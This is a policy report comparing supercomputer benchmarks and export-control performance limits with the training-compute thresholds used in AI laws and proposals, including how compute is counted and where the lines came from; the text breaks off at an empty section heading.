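*The ESIF-HPC-2 Benchmark Suite* (Chang, Carpenter and Jones, 2020) says that Linpack "fell victim to Goodhart's law" after it became the standard, and that growth in Linpack scores then began to diverge from growth in application speed. The paper cites earlier work for this and does not measure the divergence itself. The Gordon Bell figures, which run to 2014, show only a small divergence, though for unusually well-tuned programs. HPL probably did become less representative of real applications, but the evidence that people caused this by pursuing higher scores is weak.

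China's Sunway TaihuLight attracted the strongest suspicion. When it broke the HPL record in 2016, The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that its HPCG speed was only 0.3 percent of its peak. Other leading systems reached 2 or 3 percent, and Japan's K Computer reached 4.9 percent. Some people had already dismissed the previous Chinese leader, Tianhe-2, as a stunt. Yet three of that year's Gordon Bell finalists ran their programs on TaihuLight, which suggests that it was useful for more than topping the list. The low HPCG score is evidence that the design was unbalanced, but it is little evidence of why the builders chose that design.

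The ranking clearly affected the behaviour of the laboratory that ran Blue Waters, which refused to take part and never submitted an HPL result. With a peak speed of 13 petaflop/s, the machine would probably have ranked near the top in November 2012, when the leader, Titan, scored 17.6 petaflop/s on HPL. That year William Kramer, one of the project's leaders, published a critique called *Top500 Versus Sustained Performance*. Radulovic and colleagues cite it for the objection that the list assesses a system on HPL alone.

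Kramer had already developed an alternative at NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre in California. Kramer's *Sustained System Performance for HPC Systems* describes the method, which measures how long a machine takes to solve problems from several fields of science. A buyer can compare the results directly or divide them by the machine's cost or energy use. The buyer can also choose the programs and the period, so a machine that is slower on HPL may well rank higher.

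### The defence of HPL

Strohmaier and colleagues, who edit the TOP500, accept much of this criticism. They write that Linpack "was never meant to be an application proxy" and that neither the benchmark nor the list was meant to guide purchases. They wanted one reproducible test that would give a reasonable upper limit on application speed and penalise machines unsuitable for most scientific work. Linpack also had a practical advantage in the early 1990s. The rival NAS Parallel Benchmarks imitated applications more closely, but none of them had enough results to rank more than 40 percent of the systems.

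The long series of results has been useful for showing, for example, that growth slowed after 2008, from about 1,000-fold every 11 years to about 100-fold. Strohmaier and colleagues traced the cause by separating the speed of each processor from the number of processors in a machine. Speed per processor kept growing by a factor of 1.45 a year, but growth in the number of processors fell from a factor of 1.29 a year to 1.07. The last-place machine's new growth rate was therefore 1.55 a year (1.45 × 1.07), and the slowdown came mainly from the number of processors rather than their speed. A different benchmark would probably have led to the same conclusion.

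HPL also tests whether a huge machine works at all. All the processors must work together on one problem, which ruled out collections of loosely connected computers, and a single fault can ruin the run. Leland and colleagues considered this a fairly severe test of reliability, since large systems at the time had to run for a day or more without an uncorrected fault. The test has become less severe now that the two leading machines finish in under five hours.

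The defence works well for the uses the editors have in mind, including rough comparisons between machines of very different sizes. The editors and their critics agree that buyers choosing between two similar bids should test the programs they run.

### The newer benchmarks

DARPA's programme produced HPC Challenge, the most ambitious attempt to broaden the assessment. It keeps HPL and adds six tests, which multiply matrices, measure memory bandwidth, update random places in memory, transpose a matrix across the network, calculate Fourier transforms (which split a signal into its frequencies), and time messages between processors. The designers chose the tests to mark the extremes of how programs use memory, so that most real applications would fall between them. Dongarra and Luszczek recommended the suite over any ranking based on a single test.

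The suite did not replace the ranking, and one likely reason is that it had no single figure of merit. McCalpin (2003) noted this in *Composite Metrics for System Throughput in HPC* the day after the launch. Seven results describe a machine better than one does, but they do not determine which machine ranks first.

A column in Communications of the ACM argues that publishing several measurements for each machine would be more honest than forcing machines into a ranking, because they differ in several ways at once and so some pairs have no natural order.

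The latest results for HPL-MxP fit that argument. This benchmark also solves a dense set of equations, but it does most of the arithmetic at low precision, which is faster, and then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as HPL's. TOP500's June 2026 results, in exaflop/s, were:

| Machine | HPL | HPL-MxP | HPL-MxP ÷ HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
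| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |

LineShine is first on HPL but fourth on HPL-MxP, because it has no dedicated hardware for low-precision arithmetic. Aurora has less than half of LineShine's HPL speed but is almost 50 percent faster on HPL-MxP. HPCG had shown that the ranking can change with the kind of problem. HPL-MxP solves a dense problem, as HPL does, and the change of precision is enough to reverse the order of these two machines.

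El Capitan beats Frontier on HPL, HPCG and HPL-MxP, so it is reasonable to call it the faster machine. Neither El Capitan nor LineShine can be called faster overall, because LineShine is faster on HPL and HPCG, while El Capitan is more than twice as fast at low precision, which matters a great deal for AI.

Laboratories buying a supercomputer can test their own programs. Chang and colleagues describe how the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory did this for Eagle, which entered service in 2019 (Microsoft has a larger supercomputer with the same name). The laboratory looked at which programs used most of the time on its existing machine and chose four: Gaussian and VASP for chemistry and materials, LAMMPS for the movement of molecules, and Nalu for fluid flow. Nine other tests covered memory, storage, networks and similar matters. One of the nine was HPL, included as a "standard candle"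 for comparison with other machines.

Such tests are common. NERSC and several European centres have published their own sets. Leland and colleagues write that many government contracts require a new supercomputer to run the buyer's workload a certain number of times faster than the old one. Under such contracts, a misleading HPL score can do only limited damage to the purchase.

Application suites would be much harder to use than HPL for a worldwide ranking. Laboratories run different programs, so a suite that represents one laboratory's work will misrepresent another's. The programs can also be difficult to get working. Radulovic and colleagues started with a suite of 12 but could use only seven, because they could not install two and another three had problems once the measuring software was added. The suite's input data also has a fixed size, so it would eventually become too small for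 the largest machines, whereas an HPL problem can be made as large as a machine's memory can hold.

Getting results for a new benchmark is hard, even when the benchmark is simple. The Graph500, which tests searches through networks of linked data, began in 2010. By July 2015, it had results for fewer than 200 systems, including an iPad.

### The missing AI clusters

The best argument for keeping HPL is its long run of data, but that data now covers less of the world's computing. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, or 5.4 percent of the total, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is the lowest figure in the list's history. Strohmaier and colleagues reported an average of about 190 new systems per list until 2012. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) links the shortage to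 AI data centres, which are taking the new hardware.

Some commercial AI systems appear in the rankings. Microsoft's Eagle was seventh in June 2026, and SoftBank's CHIE-4 had the largest gain from HPL to HPL-MxP, with a score 24.4 times as high. But Colossus, a far larger AI cluster, is not in the top ten.

An outsider can estimate what such a cluster would score. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, points out that HPL speed grows almost in proportion to the number of chips when machines use the same chips and network. Results from 2024 suggest 36 to 43 teraflop/s for each NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. If the proportion holds at that size, a cluster would need between 51,000 and 61,000 H100s to match LineShine. The estimate also suggests that running HPL on a machine with familiar parts adds little information, since counting the chips gives nearly the same answer.

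The gaps affect trends as well as rankings. A slowdown on the list could mean that supercomputers are improving more slowly, or that the fastest-growing owners are not submitting results. In 2008 the editors could find the cause in their own data, but they cannot do that for machines that never appear in it.

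## Computer speed as a threshold in export controls

The TOP500 has no legal force, but from 1991 to 2006 the US government used another measure, a computer's calculated speed, to decide which computers needed an export licence. Fast computers help to design weapons and break codes, and the government wanted to keep them from the armed forces of countries such as Russia and China. It raised the limit from 195 million to 190 billion operations a second in ten years, mainly because ordinary machines kept reaching it. By 2000, buyers could also get around the limit by linking computers that needed no licence.

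### How exporters calculated the speed

The measure was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from a machine's specifications, without running Linpack or any other benchmark. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the Commerce Department wanted a single number that was easy to calculate, open to government audit and independent of software. An HPL score is not independent of software, since it depends on how well someone has tuned the program.

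The exporter first found how many operations a second each arithmetic unit could do, then multiplied that rate by 1/3 + w/96, where w is the length of the numbers in bits. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit one as two-thirds. The exporter then added up the adjusted rates, counting the fastest unit's in full and each of the others' at 0.75 if the units shared memory.

*Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, lists manufacturers' ratings of 1,283 MTOPS for one Pentium III Xeon chip and 8,983 MTOPS for a computer with eight of them. Both ratings fit the formula if each chip counts as two units of 733.3 MTOPS. Eight chips then have 16 units, and 733.3 × (1 + 15 × 0.75) = 8,983.

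CTP left out most of what separates HPL from HPCG. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) lists memory access times, the speed of the connections inside the computer and the way processors are linked as omissions. The formula did discount slow links between groups of processors, but the discount didn't apply to links of 20 megabytes a second or more. Officials, manufacturers and academics who met in December 1997 concluded that a machine's real performance could differ from its CTP rating by a factor of two.

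A Commerce advisory committee considered Linpack as a replacement. It objected that the score changes with the operating system, which the exporter may not know. Some manufacturers added that designers would find ways around any benchmark the government chose.

### A limit that followed the market

In 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers, with China, Russia, India and Israel among those in tier 3. The levels below come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006). Those from 1996 on apply to civilian buyers in tier 3 countries. Military buyers in those countries had lower limits until August 2000.

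| Date announced | Level (MTOPS) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Starting level |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and more uses for it |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | A commissioned study found that fast computers had advanced and spread |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Eight-processor machines expected in mid-2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Faster mass-market chips expected within six months |
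| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard for controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers coming to market |

The limit doubled every year on average, about as fast as the HPL speed of the last machine on the TOP500 was growing at the time. Some experts told GAO that the government should tie the limit to the TOP500, for example by requiring licences for any machine fast enough to make the list. The limit would probably have risen about as quickly, without anyone having to decide on each increase.

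The president's 1999 report to Congress said that the newly freed machines had important military uses and that controlling them was pointless only because they were so widely available. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment* adds that the national security agencies could not find a definite line between levels of computing power.

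GAO could not check the claim about availability, because neither the report nor the law defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The Defense Department expected manufacturers to make millions of four- and eight-processor machines, but an industry study forecast sales of fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines in 2000. The government had also partly created this availability by letting American firms export most chips freely. In 1999 AMD and Motorola were each selling a single chip that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, then the limit for a whole computer going to a military buyer in tier 3. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO was still asking for a more thorough justification when the limit reached 190,000 MTOPS.

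Congress made the measure hard to drop in 1997, when it passed a defence act that required licences or notifications for computer exports above a set number of MTOPS and obliged the president to justify every change. By 2000, according to GAO, experts in government and industry considered MTOPS outdated. Clinton said in January 2001 that the controls should end, but he kept them because the act required it. CTP stayed in use for another five years.

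### Which military uses needed which speeds

In a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford made the best attempt to connect the speed threshold to danger. They recommended basing the limits on which applications were militarily important and which machines the government could realistically control.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) updated the analysis in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They argued that a control makes sense only if some important military problem needs a fast computer, a hostile country has the skills to work on that problem, and the government can keep that country from getting such a computer. A useful limit therefore has to be above the speed of the fastest machine anyone can get and below the speed the problem requires. If the fastest machine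 anyone can get is already fast enough for the problem, no such limit exists.

McLoughlin and Fergusson list applications from the two studies, with the ratings of the computers that ran them. Comparing these with the control levels shows when the limit passed each one:

| Military use | Computer's rating (MTOPS) | Limit first above it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike aircraft design, some submarine detection | 4,000–6,000 | January 1996 |
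| Modelling shallow seabeds for submarine design | 8,000–9,000 | July 1999 |
| Turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | 15,500–17,500 | February 2000 |
| Effect of blasts on underground structures | 20,000–22,000 | August 2000 |
| Three-dimensional simulation for nuclear weapons | 46,000–76,000 | January 2001 |
| Signals from several lines of towed sonar | 120,000 or more | January 2002 |

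Within six years, the limit had risen above the rating of every use in the table. This was less serious than it looks, because the ratings describe the computers that people happened to use, and scientists tend to use the fastest machine they can afford. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, while a typical new desktop computer in 2004 was rated between 6,000 and 12,000. Speed is also not enough by itself. Simulating nuclear explosions, for example, requires data from real tests, which few countries have.

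Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were still workable but much weaker than before, since few applications met all three conditions. They could not establish which countries could use fast computers for which purposes, because the government had little information to give them. The president's August 2000 report relied on their study, but GAO found that the report covered only 22 of the 172 military applications they had recorded on machines up to 28,000 MTOPS. The report also did not assess what any of those applications would mean for national security.

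### Linking uncontrolled machines

GAO's main finding in 2000 was that the controls were "ineffective", whatever the limit, because they applied to individual machines. People were linking ordinary computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. The CTP rules added processors together only if they shared memory or if specially designed hardware connected them, so a cluster on an ordinary network counted as separate small computers.

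In late 2000, manufacturers expected to sell a four-processor computer rated at about 24,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence. Linking just three of them would give a nominal rating of 72,000 MTOPS. Actual performance would be lower because a cluster spends time sharing out the work and exchanging results, so GAO warned against simply adding the ratings. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clusters achieved up to a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

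A limit on single machines could still hinder some buyers, even when they could build clusters. Clusters were hard to run, although GAO thought this would matter less in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour. They were also unsuitable for problems that cannot be split among separate computers, and too slow for some battlefield uses. However, the government had not worked out which military uses clusters could not serve.

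The increase to 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 put the limit above the best clusters GAO had described. This removed the inconsistency by freeing more machines from the controls, without restricting clusters. A year later the government cited clusters as a reason for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The United States adopted it the following April. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is

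APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

where R is the peak speed of each processor in teraflop/s, counting only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT. A computer with vector processors reached it at a peak of 0.83 teraflop/s, and one with ordinary processors at 2.5.

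Both changes fixed real faults. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting operations on shorter numbers had overstated the scientific speed of ordinary chips by up to a factor of two. The weights reflected that vector machines usually run programs closer to their peak speed. Officials based them partly on Linpack results, so HPL eventually had some influence on the law. But a single weight for each type of processor is crude. The formula assumes that vector machines reach three times the share of peak that other machines do, but the Earth Simulator, a vector machine, had run a climate program at more than six times the share that American commodity systems reached.

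APP did not fix the clustering fault, because it excludes processors connected by ordinary networks. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, each processor in a Cray XT3 contributes 0.00156 WT, so a machine with 1,024 of them rates 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit. A cluster of four-processor computers connected by Ethernet, with the same speed per processor, rates 0.00624 WT however many computers it contains. With 256 computers, it would have as many processors as the Cray and the same peak speed, but its rating would be 256 times lower.

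The exclusion was deliberate. The government had decided to concentrate on specialised machines that few companies made, and it set the limit with Chinese clusters on the TOP500 in mind. It expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by about 90 percent, or only six applications in six months. The new control was less misleading than the old one because it no longer appeared to limit how much computing power a country could assemble. The limit still had to be raised over time, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reports another increase after a Wassenaar meeting in December 2009.

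APP also reflects the kind of computing that mattered in 2006. A chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has a rating of zero, so an AI chip built only for 16-bit work would stay below the limit however fast it was.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

Computer speed was much easier for export officials to check than training compute is for AI regulators. An official could compare a computer's rating with the manufacturer's published specifications before the sale. Nobody can count the operations used to train an AI model by examining the finished model, so regulators usually depend on the developer's own figure.

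However, officials could not tell from a computer's rating, even an accurate one, what happened to it after the sale. Russia evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM machines into a nuclear weapons laboratory, and took two years to agree to move them. A Sun computer was found at a Chinese military research institute in 1997. China allowed no inspections of delivered machines until 1998, and in January 2002 the American inspectors had a backlog of about 700.

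Clustering is less of a problem for a threshold based on training compute. The total includes the operations on every machine, so spreading the training over a thousand small computers does not reduce it. The equivalent difficulty is deciding which operations count toward which model, for instance when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one.

The pressure to raise an AI threshold should also be weaker. Refusing an export licence achieves nothing if the buyer can get the same speed elsewhere, but a rule requiring safety tests still works when many developers cross the threshold, because each new model gets tested. Wide availability is therefore a poor reason to raise an AI threshold, although regulators may raise one to save the cost of testing models that have turned out to be harmless. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold.

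The most important difference is that regulators can test an AI model's capabilities once it crosses a threshold, because the model already has most of them when training ends. Export officials could not learn much about a computer's danger by testing it, because what a computer does depends on the buyer's software, data and intentions. They had to rely on its speed because they had no better evidence, whereas an AI threshold can be used to trigger testing.

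## How training compute is counted and where laws draw the line

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its design or from the chips that trained it. The two estimates usually differ by tens of percent, which matters only near a threshold. The legal thresholds differ more, with some laws using 10²⁵ FLOP and others 10²⁶. The laws also differ in which computation they count.

### Counting from the model

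A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most models, a good estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model with two more calculations of about the same size, one to find how each parameter should change and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. These add 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6.

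A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's line.

Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. Only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, count. If the 100 billion parameters were the active part of a model with a trillion, using the larger number by mistake would give 9 × 10²⁵, which is ten times too high.

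Unlike HPL's formula for counting operations, this one is an approximation. It leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it. In a model of this size with a standard design, that work adds about 7 percent when the training passages are 8,000 tokens long and roughly doubles the total when they are 130,000 tokens long.

### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

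training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach over the whole run. An NVIDIA H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 of them do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 26 days. (The earlier figure of 37 days for 10,000 A100s to reach 10²⁵ assumed full speed. At 40 percent they would need 93.)

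Meta published enough about its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to try both methods. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours at around 40 percent utilisation, so the second gives 4.4 × 10²⁵. The second figure is 16 percent higher, probably because some of the chip-hours were used for later training stages or lost to interruptions.

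The hardware method can give the wrong result if it uses the peak speed for the wrong numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so this mistake doubles or halves the estimate. The AI laws count all operations equally, whatever their precision, unlike the old CTP formula for computer exports, which weighted them by precision.

Repeated work can also inflate the count. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Repeating the whole forward calculation adds 2 operations per parameter per token, raising the total from 6 to 8. A hardware count may include these extra operations because the chips perform them, but they don't improve the model.

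### Small differences near a line

The table starts from the model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |
| 45 percent utilisation instead of 40 | 1.01 × 10²⁵ |
| Repeated calculations included | 1.20 × 10²⁵ |
| Synthetic data included | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |
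| Reinforcement learning included | 1.06 × 10²⁵ |

Each of these changes alone takes the model over 10²⁵ but leaves it far below 10²⁶. An outsider who has to guess the number of tokens or the utilisation could easily be wrong by more than the table assumes.

Synthetic data is text generated by a model for use in training. Generating text takes only the forward calculation, so generating 6 trillion tokens with a model of the same size takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates attempts at questions or tasks, and training reinforces the good ones. If it generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them, each token takes 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, which adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

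### What the rules count

Whether the last two rows of the table matter depends on the law. LawAI notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. They leave out trial runs and anything after pretraining. Counted this way, the example stays at 9 × 10²⁴.

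The EU AI Act's wider definition covers all compute used to improve a model's capabilities before release, including compute for synthetic data and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The example exceeds the threshold under this definition.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that the total includes later fine-tuning and RL. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer that used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 10²⁵ to generate the training text could argue that its model was below the threshold. The law counts "integer or floating-point operations", so training with integer arithmetic doesn't exempt a model.

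Rules differ on how to treat a company that modifies someone else's model. California adds the compute used for the changes to the original model's compute. Read literally, this means that even a light modification of a model above 10²⁶ operations produces another model above 10²⁶. Under SB 1047, the earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, fine-tuning would have created a new covered model only if it took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to LawAI. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original compute. A fixed threshold for fine-tuning is easier to apply when outsiders don't know the original model's compute, but a proportion accounts for the model's size.

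None of these totals includes inference compute, the operations a finished model uses to answer its users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU Act nor the former American reporting rule addresses it. The EU total does include inference whose purpose is to train a model, such as generating synthetic data.

### Who reports the figure

Developers count their own training compute. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that a planned model will cross that threshold. The Commission's guidelines accept either counting method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10²⁵.

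A 30 percent margin of error in the compute count is reasonable for a first filter. Predictions of a model's capability from its compute are much more uncertain than that, so a more exact count would take more work without making the threshold much more accurate.

In California, developers must decide for themselves whether they are above the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies SB 53 should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

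### The rules side by side

The table gives the main duty that each threshold triggers. The last row is a proposal by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Main duty | Money test | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security and test results to the Commerce Department | None | Commerce Department |
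| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | None | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data | None | Commission |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature |
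| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Revenue above $500 million | Legislature |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | None | Government, by decree |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | 10²⁵ | Publish test results and risk reports, and hire an outside evaluator | AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion | A government agency, after yearly reviews |

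Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 315's main addition is a requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The duties in the table are fairly light, partly for political reasons. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law.

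The thresholds affect very different developers. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent utilisation, 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000, 10²⁵ costs $14 million and 10²⁶ costs $140 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. A university department could pay for 10²³ FLOP, which is the EU's lower threshold. Above it, a model that can produce text, images or video will normally count as "general-purpose", which brings only the documentation duties, not the safety tests.

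A revenue test excludes smaller companies, but also a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. Under SB 53, such a laboratory would avoid the heavier duties however large its models were. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would include it.

Executive Order 14110 set two further thresholds. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it lowered the training threshold to 10²³ FLOP, presumably because a small specialised model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It also required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. This second threshold is based on speed, like those in the old export controls. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster at this threshold would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

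The EU is unusual in letting officials overrule the compute threshold in both directions. The developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, after considering factors such as its parameters, training data, test scores, input types and number of users. For example, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. California defines a frontier model by its compute line, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls outside the law even if it is unusually dangerous.

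The last column of the table could matter because an agency can adjust a number in months, whereas a legislature may take years or never do so. This kind of delay kept CTP in use for years after experts considered it outdated. California has partly guarded against it by telling its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature still has to act on them.

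### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

EU negotiators based their figure on the models that existed when they agreed on it. The Act targets models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced ones, and the negotiators needed a number to represent this. In December 2023 the Commission explained that 10²⁵ covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the leading models at the time. Rijo cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, in which GPT-4 was the first model to exceed the threshold.

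President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. The order gave no reason for the number. No publicly known model had used that much compute, so the threshold seems to have been aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, before the department had replaced the number.

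By then, SB 1047 had already used the same figure. SB 53 and the New York law later used it too, as did South Korea, whose AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. SB 53 also repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which suggests that its drafters copied the definition along with the number.

Both figures are round powers of ten based on the largest models of 2023, not on evidence that models become dangerous at that level. Officials had set the export-control limits in a similar way, based on the computers on the market.

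Anthropic (2026) says it bases the criteria in its framework on "our current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", but it doesn't explain why it chose 10²⁵. It accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

### The federal bill that Anthropic drafted

Anthropic published the framework in June 2026 and then turned it into a draft bill, which it gave to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Anthropic's name does not appear in the text, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirming that the draft is a "translation of those ideas into legislative language".

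*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 37-page draft, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification. Like California's law, the draft has two tiers of developer and a revenue test of $500 million. Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days, and the Commerce Department would be the regulator. The "Findings" section, where a bill usually sets out its reasons, is empty, so the draft doesn't explain the choice of 10²⁵ either.

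A model above the compute threshold would be evaluated, but its developer could still train and release it. To block it, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court could initially suspend the model for 45 days.

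The framework and the draft seem to differ on how easily the rules could change. Under the framework, a government agency reviews the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does not discuss the compute line, but it would be just as hard to move if only Congress could change it.

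Some critics said the draft would make dangerous models too hard to block, and others said its compute threshold would eventually cover startups. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

### Lines that trigger scrutiny and lines that forbid training

All the laws in the table use compute to decide who has to do something extra. Some proposals for international agreements would use it to decide what nobody may do. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the figures in four of them:

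- *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban training above 10²⁷.
- *Building the Pause Button* would ban training above 10²⁵.
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor training above 10²² and ban it above 10²⁴. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³.

A developer planning to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the Commission under EU law, apply for a licence under two of these proposals, and give up the project under the other two.

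Errors in the count matter more under a ban. A developer slightly above the EU's threshold can carry out the tests and release its model, so it loses little by admitting that it is above the threshold. Under a ban it would lose the whole project, so it would have a strong reason to underestimate its compute or hide the training. Governments could no longer rely on the developer's own figure and would have to find and monitor the chips.

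The strictest of the four proposals would do this by monitoring even small clusters, starting at 16 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 of these chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring training, but five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban. The owner of a slightly smaller, unmonitored cluster would therefore be unlikely to break the ban without more chips.

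Larger hidden clusters are the main problem. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, mainly by its cooling equipment, unless the owner has disguised it. Such a centre would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days at 40 percent utilisation. If a government set its ban at a lower threshold, it would have to find smaller centres. A centre with 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, and its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel.

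## Where training compute predicts capability

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute can generally do more, and on the whole they can. For models that one developer trains in the same way, compute predicts test scores to within a few percentage points. When models of the same generation differ a hundredfold in compute, those trained with more are reliably more capable. But compute is a poor guide to the relative capability of models that different developers trained with similar amounts.

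More training compute lowers a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and models with a lower loss usually do better on tests. The relation between compute and loss is much more regular than the one between loss and test performance.

### From compute to loss

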